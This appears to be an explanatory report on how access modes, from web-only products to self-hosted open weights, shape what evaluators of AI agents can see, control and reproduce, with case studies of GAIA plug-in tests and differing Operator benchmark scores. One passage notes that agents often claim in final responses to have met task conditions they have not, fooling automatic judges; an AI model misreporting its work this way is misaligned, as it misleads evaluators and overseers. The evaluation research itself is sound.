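# Evaluating closed web-interface agents and open-weight agents: what each kind of access lets evaluators inspect and reproduce

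## What ways are there to reach an AI agent, and what does each let an evaluator see and set?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and instructions that let it carry out a task in several steps, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or booking a flight. Companies that sell agents, researchers who build them and outside auditors all test them. Some tests measure capability, meaning how many tasks of a given kind the agent completes, and audits look for faults and dangers.

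An evaluator can use ChatGPT in a browser or write a program that sends requests to OpenAI's servers. For some models, including several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, an evaluator with enough hardware can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run the model themselves. The evaluator's route to the agent, called the access mode, determines which parts of the agent they can choose, which parts they can watch, and whether they can run the same test again later.

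### What an agent consists of

An agent's model produces text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, and repeating. It cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold, also called the harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls, and controls when it stops. Tools are the functions the scaffold provides, such as a search engine or a command line. The environment is whatever the agent's actions can change, such as a repository or an airline's database.

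At each step of the loop, the scaffold assembles the task, the instructions and the history so far into a context $c_t$. The model produces a proposal $y_t$, drawn from its distribution $M(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The scaffold checks the proposal, executes the action if its rules permit, reads the environment's response, and builds the next context. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the agent as $H_h[M_m]$, meaning harness $h$ applied to model $m$, with the environment outside the agent. The model receives only $c_t$, so whoever controls the context strongly influences the result, and the access mode determines whether that is the vendor or the evaluator.

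A benchmark score therefore reflects the whole assembly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, likewise defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model working together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, inside the standardised SEAL scaffold, and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models all running in SEAL.

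They argue more broadly that, on long tasks and among closely matched models, the scaffold often matters more than the model. The older SWE-bench leaderboard only partly supports this. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) used public metadata to identify the model and scaffold behind each entry. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst results was 15.6 points. But in a simple additive fit, model effects spanned a wider range (47.9 points) than scaffold effects (37.6 points). The two findings can both be right, because the leaderboard mixes strong and weak models, which the thesis explicitly excludes, and nobody assigned scaffolds to models at random.

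How much the scaffold changes the ranking of models also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether different scaffolds rank the same models similarly. The reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents rerun the computations of scientific papers, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The second figure is imprecise (its interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577), but a ranking of models on web tasks may still depend mostly on the scaffold used.

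### Six access modes

A web-only agent has no programming interface, so people use it through its maker's site or app. The evaluator has the questions, the answers as displayed, and the date. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as one in which a hidden procedure turns input text into output text. That procedure may contain one or more language models, along with filters, web search and stored facts about the user.

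*Plug-in inside a website.* A plug-in is a third-party tool that a user switches on inside a vendor's chat product (vendors also say "app" or "connector"). An evaluator who only uses a plug-in has the same access as any website user, and the plug-in company's server is one more thing that may change. An evaluator who writes the plug-in can also log what the agent asked for and when, because the model's calls arrive at the evaluator's own server. The vendor still controls the model, the scaffold and the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's message).

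*Vendor's command-line product.* Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are programs that a user installs and runs in a terminal. The scaffold runs on the evaluator's machine and works on files the evaluator supplies, while the model normally stays on the vendor's servers. The evaluator has a numbered release of the program, the files from before and after the run, and whatever log the program writes.

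An *API* is a programming interface that lets software send requests to a model on its maker's or a host's servers. Evaluators can supply their own scaffold, tools and environment, and use the API only for the model. They have a record of every request they sent and every response they got.

*Open weights rented from a host.* This works the same way, except that the model is open-weight and a hosting company runs it. The evaluator can also keep a copy of the weights, but still can't see the host's serving software or hardware.

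An evaluator who self-hosts an open-weight agent runs the downloaded weights on machines they control. They have the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the serving software, the scaffold and all the logs.

In each mode, can the evaluator do the following?

| Access mode | Pin the version | See the system prompt | Set sampling | Swap tools | Get the full trace | See internals | Run it thousands of times | Run it in two years |
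|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website only | No | Rarely | No | No | No | No | With difficulty | Rarely |
| Plug-in | No | Rarely | No | Add one | Own tool's calls only | No | With difficulty | Rarely |
| Vendor's command-line product | Scaffold yes, model partly | Sometimes | Rarely | Partly | Actions yes, reasoning partly | No | Yes | Rarely |
| API | By name | Own prompt only | Rarely on new models | Yes | Actions yes, reasoning partly | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
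| Open weights, rented | Weights yes, serving no | Own prompt only | Usually | Yes | Depends on the host | Rarely | Yes | Yes, perhaps elsewhere |
| Open weights, self-hosted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If hardware allows | Yes, with a saved copy |

Pinning a model's version means fixing the exact version so that a later run uses the same one. Evaluators can't do this through a website. Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly and has not always announced the changes or given them to all users at once. An API is better because the evaluator can request a dated snapshot, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but they still have to trust the vendor not to change the model behind that name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists "model-version attestation", or proof that the model behind a name has stayed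 the same, among the field's unsolved problems.

An evaluator can keep an old release of a command-line product, but the program calls a model that the vendor can withdraw. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that runs every model in one common scaffold, avoids product harnesses partly because they change between releases, so a score obtained inside one "cannot be reproduced once the harness updates". With a rented open-weight model, the weights are fixed, but the host chooses the hardware, the software versions and the quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory), and each of these can change the output.

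Most chat products put a hidden, undocumented system prompt before the user's question. Claude is one of the few whose maker publishes any of it. Command-line products vary in how much they reveal. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, so an evaluator can read how it builds its instructions. Through an API or a model host, the evaluator writes the instructions but cannot confirm that nothing else surrounds them. Vendors sometimes disclose that something does. For example, safety classifiers screen requests to Fable 5.1 and can decline them, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

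**Sampling.** Older descriptions of API access are out of date on sampling settings, the numbers that control how randomly a model picks its next token. Evaluators used to set the best-known one, temperature, to zero to make runs as repeatable as possible. *MUIAnno* (2026), a benchmark on phone screens, still lists "deterministic generation settings" among its defences against drift in API models, but vendors have been removing the control. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says that the API version of October 21, 2026 returns an error for temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to delete temperature and top_p whenever the model's reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, the API ignores a custom temperature. This is arguably the worst variant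 for an evaluator, because an old test script runs without an error and its author may believe that the setting took effect. On many of these models, evaluators can still adjust reasoning effort, a coarse setting for how much the model works before answering. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even when temperature was available, closed APIs did not offer fully deterministic output.

Website users can change an agent's tools only through the switches the vendor provides. With an API, the evaluator defines the tools, though on Claude Fable 5.1 they can no longer force the model to call one. Command-line products offer an intermediate level of control. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues ran four general-purpose harnesses, including Codex CLI, on the same tasks with matched tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, but kept each harness's native prompts and tool interfaces.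 They also ran Codex CLI with models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba. So with some of these products, an evaluator can replace the model more cleanly than they can replace the built-in tools.

A **trace** is the record of an agent's steps: reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. An evaluator who runs the scaffold through an API has all the tool calls, because their own software executed them, but may not get the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that Claude Haiku 5.5's responses leave out the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* page describes a similar default. A summary helps somewhat, but it is not the reasoning itself. An evaluator who hosts the weights can save every reasoning token, because the reasoning is ordinary output. If the evaluator rents a hosting service instead, the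 service might return all of the reasoning or only some of it.

The type of access affects how many runs an evaluator can do. Without an API, an evaluator has to send each question through a web page designed for one person's conversation, so asking a hundred questions five times each takes five hundred conversations. With software access, only money and rate limits restrict the number of runs. The experiments in *When Agents Fail* produced 52,168 recorded runs across 111 settings, many of them through command-line harnesses. Self-hosting avoids usage fees but requires hardware, and the largest open-weight models need more of it than most academic groups own.

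Most closed models are available for less than two years. Anthropic retired the August 2025 snapshot of Claude Opus 4.1 after exactly twelve months and the September 2025 snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen. OpenAI's deprecation schedule gives the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 sixteen months, ending on December 11, 2026. Some models last longer. Claude Haiku 3 was available for 25 months, and an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will reach 29. Access sometimes continues after retirement. Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 3 open to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API, but does not promise the same for other models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. An evaluator planning a follow-up study cannot count on a longer lifespan or continued access, and Anthropic itself lists researchers' loss of models they need for comparative work among the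 downsides of retirement.

Open weights avoid the problem if someone keeps a copy. *MUIAnno* tested its open models through APIs, like its closed ones, but argues that including them still helps because other researchers can download and retest the same models.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors usually describe access in terms borrowed from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the definitions in common use. Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the activations of some neurons or the probabilities from which the model samples its next token. White-box access is full access to the system: the weights, all the activations, the gradients (how the output would change with a small change to each weight or input)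 and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

With black-box access, an auditor can run a test set, try to trick the system by hand, or let a program search for harmful prompts by trial and error. Attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of the model's internal mechanisms need white-box access or a near equivalent that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. This lets the auditor run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

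Most of these categories map easily onto the six modes. Websites, plug-ins and command-line products with a closed model give black-box access. Self-hosted weights give white-box access to the model. De facto white-box access matches none of the six, because an auditor gets it only by arrangement with the developer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) places two tiers of access between plain querying and possession of the weights: seeing log probabilities and being able to fine-tune. Commercial APIs have offered both. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 guide tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities, along with temperature, and the company is closing self-serve fine-tuning, starting in May 2026 with organisations that had never used it and ending on January 6, 2027 with all remaining customers. An ordinary API customer of GPT-6 Astra therefore has something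 close to pure black-box access. They see no further into the model than someone using a website, but they have far more control over the prompt, the tools, the environment and the number of runs. The term "black-box" describes how much an evaluator can see of the model and covers little of what they can control, so an audit report that gives only that term leaves out much of what a reader needs.

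Authors also define these terms differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigating incidents, define grey-box access as having the deployment records (logs, system prompts and tool-call traces). A firm that runs its own scaffold around a rented closed model has grey-box access under their definition but black-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition. Casper and colleagues' definitions suit evaluation better because they distinguish the model's internals from the scaffold's records.

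Outside-the-box access provides information about a system, such as its training data, and is separate from access to the model itself. It doesn't by itself let an evaluator query the model, and downloading the weights doesn't provide it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines model access and information into three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. These are sensible packages for a developer to offer an auditor, but open-weight releases often don't fit them, since a company can publish every parameter and say almost nothing about the training data. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit.

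### Open-weight is less than open-source

Michaelov and colleagues define an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input and read off the whole probability distribution. This is enough to run the model but not to know how it was made, because the training data and training code may still be secret. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI goes further, requiring the code used to train and run the model and detailed information about the data.

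Weights are enough to measure how often a model solves a task. But an evaluator may also need the training data to find out whether the model solves the task because the answers were in that data. Michaelov and colleagues accordingly rate open weights as only "sometimes" sufficient for research into a model's mechanisms.

An agent's scaffold has its own licence, so an open-source scaffold can run a closed model, as *Claw-Eval*'s published scaffold does with Claude. Anyone can read how that agent builds its context and handles errors, but only Anthropic can inspect the model. An agent described as "open-source" may therefore have only an open scaffold. The benchmark AstaBench labels its entries by openness, so readers can at least see the difference.

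### Repeating, reproducing and verifying

People use "replicates" to mean quite different things, and an access mode may allow one kind of replication but rule out another.

Repeating a run means running the same agent on the same task again. Evaluators do this within a single study because agents vary from run to run. Anthropic's guide calls each attempt a trial. One trial is little evidence of how reliably an agent performs. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. Evaluators can repeat runs under every access mode while the product is available, but on a website they may not notice that the agent has changed between trials.

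Reproduction means running the stated method again, usually by someone else, and getting the same result within the expected noise. This requires a complete description of the agent, and the agent must still exist. Either condition can fail. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found three submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard with the same scaffold name and the same model, at different dates; they solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. The spread is far too wide for chance, and the paper attributes it to changes in the scaffold that were not reflected in its name. A well-known 2023 study of closed models reported that the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers had shifted by up to 60% between March and June of that year. Neither of the GPT-3.5 versions tested is still available, so nobody can run the comparison again.

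Result verification requires less, because someone can check the score of recorded outputs without being able to run the system, but it does need good records. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) describes software that saves each run as one bundle, with the prompt template, the model revision, the benchmark version, all raw predictions and the final scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state what model access their test required and publish result files where possible, or else explain how others could get them.

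Suppose an evaluator put 300 questions to a web-only research agent and saved the answers, and the company then withdrew the product. Another researcher could still rescore the answers after correcting a mistake in the answer key, apply a stricter grader, or count how many answers cite a source. They could not ask new questions or test whether the agent would answer the same question the same way twice. If the agent's job was to act, the saved answers may not be enough even for rescoring. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Nobody can check that afterwards unless the evaluator also saved the state of the database.

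## How are agents tested when they can be used only through a website?

Two OpenAI products, both since shut down, show how evaluators test web-only agents. Researchers tested ChatGPT with plug-ins in 2023. OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025. OpenAI and three outside groups published success rates for Operator of 87%, 69%, 61% and 10%.

### GAIA and the ChatGPT plug-ins

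*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. Each question has a single short answer, so a program can grade a reply by comparing it with the answer key. This suits a web-only product well, since grading requires only the last line of the reply. The questions have three levels: Level 1 usually takes no more than five steps and one tool, Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 can take any number of either.

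The strongest assistant in the study was GPT-4 with plug-ins, which OpenAI offered only through the ChatGPT website, so the team typed in the questions by hand. Before entering each question, they guessed which tools it needed and selected either ChatGPT's Advanced Data Analysis mode, which ran code and read files, or up to three third-party plug-ins. They often chose a link reader, a web browser and a tool for computation.

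| System | How the team reached it | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 466 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | API | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | Open scaffold, model by API | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with plug-ins | Website, by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

The last column is an average weighted by the number of questions at each level (146, 245 and 75). For the plug-ins, this average is 14.6%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 15%.

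Mialon and colleagues called the plug-in result an "oracle" estimate partly because a person who had read the question chose the tools, which an assistant should do for itself. The 14.6% score therefore reflects GPT-4 with human help, and the paper itself describes the arrangement as a collaboration. They also used the term because the tools were unstable. Plug-ins changed or vanished from the store, and OpenAI withdrew its own search tool because it could get around paywalls, then brought it back. The team therefore presented the score as a guess at what GPT-4 could do with stable plug-ins that it selected automatically, and warned that others could not easily reproduce it. "Oracle" slightly overstates the result, since the tools the team chose may not have been the best ones.

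AutoGPT is an open-source scaffold that picks its own tools. The paper identifies the version by its git hash, a code for one exact state of a program's source files, so anyone can still download the same scaffold. They may not be able to get the same GPT-4 behind it, because that was an API model. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the team ran the questions three times and reported spreads of 2.5 and 2.1 points at Level 1. The paper gives no spread for the plug-in result. Its 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo at Level 1 is too large to be explained by variation between runs, so the plug-ins, together with the person choosing them, almost certainly helped. No one knows how much the 30.3% score would have changed on a second attempt.

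Nobody can make that second attempt now. Users could no longer start conversations with plug-ins from March 19, 2024, and existing conversations ended on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI replaced plug-ins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build without coding. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as claiming "full feature parity" with plug-ins. Even if GPTs have the same features, they don't restore the particular third-party tools that the GAIA team used.

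The benchmark has stayed in use longer than the product. Mialon and colleagues published 166 questions with answers and withheld the answers to the other 300 for a public leaderboard. A team can run its own agent on those 300, using any scaffold, and submit the answers for scoring. This normally doesn't require typing into a chat page, and they intended API access to be the usual route from the start.

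### Operator's score from OpenAI

OpenAI launched Operator on January 23, 2025, for US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan, and at first offered it only through a website. Operator used a browser running on OpenAI's machines, and users followed along on the site. Its model, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), received screenshots of web pages and acted on them with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it planned to offer CUA through the API soon.

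OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* reports that the model completed 87.0% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. In its results table, this equals the best earlier score by a specialised browsing agent and far exceeds the 56.0% of the best earlier agent that used an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard. A supplement, *CUA eval extra information* (2025), explains that OpenAI ran the test in Operator's own browser because the model navigates by clicking the visible search bar and back button. The test conditions were therefore fairly close to the product in this respect.

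OpenAI could still adjust things that its customers could not. For OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it moved the dock from the left of the screen to the right after finding that this improved performance.

### Emergence WebVoyager: 68.6%

For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had passed or soon would, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. About 15% were questions about facts that a model could recall or find with one search, such as the 100-metre world record. Some were ambiguous, such as an instruction to "book" a hotel near the Louvre when the task's writers only wanted the agent to find one.

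The audit also compared eleven published WebVoyager results, several of them for open-source agents. Only three included the location of the runs, and only three included a rule for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Teams that reported how many tasks they dropped had dropped between zero and 55. For Operator, Akkil and colleagues list the number of dropped tasks, the judging method, the location and the treatment of CAPTCHAs as unknown. Listing the judging method as unknown may be a little harsh, because OpenAI's supplement does cover scoring.

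The replacement benchmark has 535 tasks, 35 for each of fourteen sites and 45 for search engines. Every task names the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script now fills in the dates on the day of the test, for example with a hotel stay starting 20 days ahead. This matters because an agent often has to click through a calendar month by month, so a distant date makes the task longer. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. The evaluator may retry after a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage, but never after the agent's own mistake, including a crash caused by a bug in the agent.

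For each Operator run, the team recorded video of the whole interaction, logged the time and saved the final answer. Two researchers independently reviewed each run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, and its success rate by website ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple. Tasks took from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

Most of the study's authors work for Emergence AI, which makes a rival agent called Agent-E. The video and the published criteria partly protect against bias. A bigger limitation is that the study tested only Operator on the new tasks, so it doesn't show whether the other high WebVoyager scores would fall as far.

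### Online-Mind2Web: 61.3%

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the WebVoyager benchmark was too easy. To check, they built a deliberately simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 tasks from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites and excludes sites with strong bot protection. The team tested six agents, including Operator, starting each on the relevant site and telling it not to use Google. Because Operator had no API, they collected its screenshots and action descriptions from the web interface. At least two people judged every run from the task, actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

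Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 came next at 56.3%, and the other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Those four included three open-source scaffolds (SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use), all running a dated snapshot of GPT-4o.

To save money, Xue and colleagues stopped the open-source agents after 25 steps and Claude 3.7 after 50, and turned off Claude's thinking mode. They give no limit for Operator, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots and lasted up to 44 minutes on hard tasks. On the tasks it completed, Operator took about 2.6 times as many steps as a person. Some of its lead over the open-source agents may come from being allowed to run longer. Its five-point lead over Claude is also small enough to be due to chance, since there were only 300 tasks.

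### Mind2Web 2: 10%

The lowest score comes from *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which has 130 much harder tasks that involve a lot of searching, such as compiling a list of white furniture from IKEA within a budget. On a sample of 30, people took an average of 18 minutes and opened about 110 pages per task. The agent has to return a written answer with a link supporting each claim.

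A judging program specific to each task grades the answer with a tree of yes-or-no checks, 50 nodes on average. Some checks are critical, so failing one fails the whole branch above it. The others earn partial credit. If $K(v)$ is the set of critical checks directly under a node $v$ and $N(v)$ the set of non-critical ones, the score of the node is

$$
s(v)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } s(u)<1 \text{ for some } u\in K(v),\\[4pt]
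\dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u\in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if every } u\in K(v) \text{ scores 1 and } N(v)\neq\emptyset,\\[4pt]
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In the furniture task, each of the five items earns partial credit, but the total price is critical, so a list scores zero if its total falls outside $200 to $600. Operator's list cost $1,277.97, so it scores zero even if every item is white and comes from IKEA. "Full success" means a score of 1 at the top of the tree.

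On Mind2Web 2, Operator fully succeeded on 10% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 0.26. The best system, OpenAI Deep Research, fully succeeded on 28%, and people on 54% of the sample of 30 tasks. Much of Operator's trouble was with citations. It would visit the right page, then give a link that was wrong by a few words or leave the link out. OpenAI built Operator to operate websites, but Mind2Web 2 mostly rewards finding and citing information, so the 10% is a poor guide to how well Operator could fill in a form.

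The judging programs need only the answer and the pages it cites, which again suits closed products. They also seem reliable. A human evaluator checked 720 individual verdicts and disagreed with 35, but a review found that the human was wrong in 27 of those cases. Gou and colleagues put the programs' accuracy at 99%. However, they reviewed only the disagreements, so they would have missed any error that the person and the program both made.

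According to the appendix, the team ran every system three times per task between April and June 2025, with the same instructions before each question: don't ask follow-up questions, search the web, and cite a source for every claim. Operator repeatedly omitted citations, so the team added a sentence to its prompt requiring a separate link for every item in a list. In its description of the settings, the team doesn't specify whether a person or a script entered the prompts. The text names OpenAI Deep Research as the other system with altered instructions, but the heading above the second altered prompt names Gemini Deep Research.

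When a product reported how long it had worked, the evaluators used that time. Otherwise, they timed it by hand, but only on the 30 sampled tasks, so for consistency all the published times come from those 30. Operator took 9.7 minutes on average.

Running every task three times showed that Operator's success on a task depended partly on the run, which the other evaluations of Operator could not show. Operator succeeded on 10% of tasks in a single attempt, on average, and on 17% at least once in three attempts. If it had always solved the same tasks, the second figure would also have been 10%. If each attempt had had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, it would have been about 27%.

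### Why the scores are so far apart

Luck in which tasks the evaluators happened to include does not explain it. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the 95% sampling margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For Emergence WebVoyager,

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.686\times 0.314}{535}}\approx 0.039,
$$

or 3.9 points. For 61.3% of 300 tasks, the margin is 5.5 points. OpenAI's own figure has a margin too, about 2.6 points if it kept nearly all 643 tasks. The gaps to 87% are 18.4 and 25.7 points, several times larger than any of these. The formula treats tasks as independent, which is optimistic when 35 of them share a website and success ranges from 35% to 100% between websites. But Emergence WebVoyager mostly keeps the original sites, so a different choice of sites can't explain much of its gap either.

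Task difficulty clearly explains some of the difference in scores. Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web 2 are different tests from WebVoyager, so there is no reason to expect their scores to match. The comparison between 87% and 68.6% is more interesting because the second score comes from a revision of the first benchmark.

Replacing easy tasks with harder ones probably accounts for less than half of the gap on its own. If Operator solved all of the easiest 15% of the original tasks, it earned 72 of its 87 percentage points on the rest. Its score would then drop to 79.5% if it solved half of the harder replacements, and to 72% if it failed them all. This calculation is rough because Akkil and colleagues also changed other tasks.

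Dropping tasks can have a similar effect. The open-source agent Browser Use reported 89% after its makers excluded 55 tasks as impossible, but many were merely difficult, according to Akkil and colleagues. Counting all 55 as failures would reduce the score to about 81%. OpenAI also removed some tasks, and if it removed as many as Browser Use did, the same correction would lower its 87% score to roughly 80%. Other teams edited tasks instead. The makers of Skyvern, another browsing agent, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

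An agent's score also depends on how its runs are judged. Xue and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human reviewers, who put Operator's success rate at 61.3%. The team's own judge, WebJudge, put it at 71.8% when running on GPT-4o and 58.3% when running on the stronger o4-mini. WebVoyager's original automatic judge, also on GPT-4o, agreed with the human reviewers on only 76.7% of Operator's runs, partly because it reads the agent's final response, and agents often claim to have met conditions that they haven't. Partial human checking can also bias a score. Browser Use's makers had people recheck the runs that the automatic judge marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as successes, so corrections could only raise the score.

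Together, a lenient judge and a few dozen dropped tasks could therefore produce an 18-point gap. No direct evidence shows that this happened with OpenAI's 87%, and finding out would require OpenAI's task list and recordings.

### Which causes come from web-only access

Most of these problems would remain if Operator were open. Browser Use and Agent-E are open-source, but their WebVoyager evaluations differ in the number of tasks, the judge and how CAPTCHAs were handled.

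| Cause of differing scores | Due to web-only access? | Would it affect an open agent on the live web? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or edited tasks | No | Yes |
| Outdated or shifted dates | No | Yes |
| Rules on retries | No | Yes |
| Location of the browser | Partly | Yes, though the evaluator can choose it |
| CAPTCHAs and blocking | Partly | Yes |
| Human help during a run | Partly | Less, since the evaluator can script the replies |
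| Choice of judge | Partly | Yes, with more evidence for the judge to use |
| Unequal step limits | Yes | No, the evaluator can set the limit |
| Unannounced or forced change of model | Yes | No, with a saved copy of the weights |

An agent's task can change with its location because websites vary by country. The sports site ESPN rearranges its home page, Amazon changes language, and European visitors have to handle cookie banners. Akkil and colleagues recommend running tests from a US internet address. An evaluator with an open agent can do this with a rented server or a VPN. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so websites presumably responded to the location of those servers rather than the evaluator's.

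CAPTCHAs stop open agents too, and Agent-E's developers counted the blocked tasks as failures. OpenAI trained Operator to hand control to the user for CAPTCHAs, logins and payment details, and to ask for approval before significant actions such as placing an order. The evaluator therefore has to decide what a user would have done. If one team solves the CAPTCHA and another lets the run fail, they will report different scores for identical behaviour by the agent. An evaluator who has the scaffold can write a fixed reply to every such request. One who has only the website can at best follow a written rule, as Akkil and colleagues did, or tell the agent in the prompt not to ask questions, as Gou and colleagues did.

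Web-only access also limits which automatic judges evaluators can use. Xue and colleagues couldn't use AgentTrek, one of the judges they tried, on Operator because it needs the agent's intermediate thoughts, which Operator didn't provide. Partly for this reason, they designed WebJudge to work from screenshots and actions alone, which Operator did display. If a product showed only a final answer, evaluators could still run a test like GAIA or Mind2Web 2, but they couldn't judge whether the agent had applied the right filter on a shopping site.

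Missing records also make failures harder to explain. The only open-source system in *Mind2Web 2*, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, scored 11%, about the same as Operator. Its logs showed that many failures were software errors a developer could fix, in which the model called the search tool in the wrong format and the run ended early. For the closed systems, Gou and colleagues say they could not fully interpret the differences in performance or estimate the computing cost, and they offer completion time and answer length as partial substitutes.

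The change of model is the cause most clearly tied to web-only access. While Operator was still a research preview, OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control*. The API version stayed on GPT-4o, so after that even tests through the API didn't show how the website product performed. OpenAI's 87% score dates from the launch, so it describes the first model. The later scores may describe either model, or a mixture of the two in a study that lasted three months. All four results are reported under the name Operator, which doesn't identify the model tested.

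### The labour

Typing in questions is the smaller part of the work. In the GAIA study, ChatGPT with plug-ins took about half a minute per question, so waiting for answers to the 391 questions in Levels 1 and 2 would take under four hours, not counting the time to choose plug-ins and copy answers. Operator was far slower, at 9.7 minutes per task on *Mind2Web 2*. The three runs of 120 tasks behind the published scores add up to about 58 hours. Operator allowed several conversations at once, so nobody had to wait the full 58 hours, but somebody had to be available in case it asked for help.

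Judging takes even longer when people do it. Xue and colleagues had two annotators judge each of 1,800 runs from six agents, which required at least 3,600 judgements, and a single Operator run could contain more than 100 screenshots. Akkil and colleagues needed 1,070 reviews for one agent, but they still recommend human judgement until someone validates an automatic judge more thoroughly. Xue and colleagues are more willing to automate because the automatic judge WebJudge agrees with people about 85% of the time and ranks agents in roughly the right order. Both positions are reasonable, since a judge with 85% agreement can distinguish an agent with a 30% success rate from one with 60%, but will struggle to distinguish two agents a few points apart.

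*Mind2Web 2* shifts the labour from grading answers to preparing the test. Building the tasks and judging programs took over 1,000 hours, but grading another system's answers then takes little work. The evaluation also relied partly on the goodwill of staff from Hugging Face and the Grok team, who helped evaluate their own systems.

Few evaluators repeat their runs on web-only agents, presumably because of this labour. They usually spend the effort on more tasks or another product instead, so they have no measure of how much the agent's results vary between runs.

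### When the product closes

Operator had its own website for only about half a year. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's functions into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, and announced that the separate site would close within weeks, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). Akkil and colleagues published their 68.6% result in 2026, after the site had closed, so readers could not check it.

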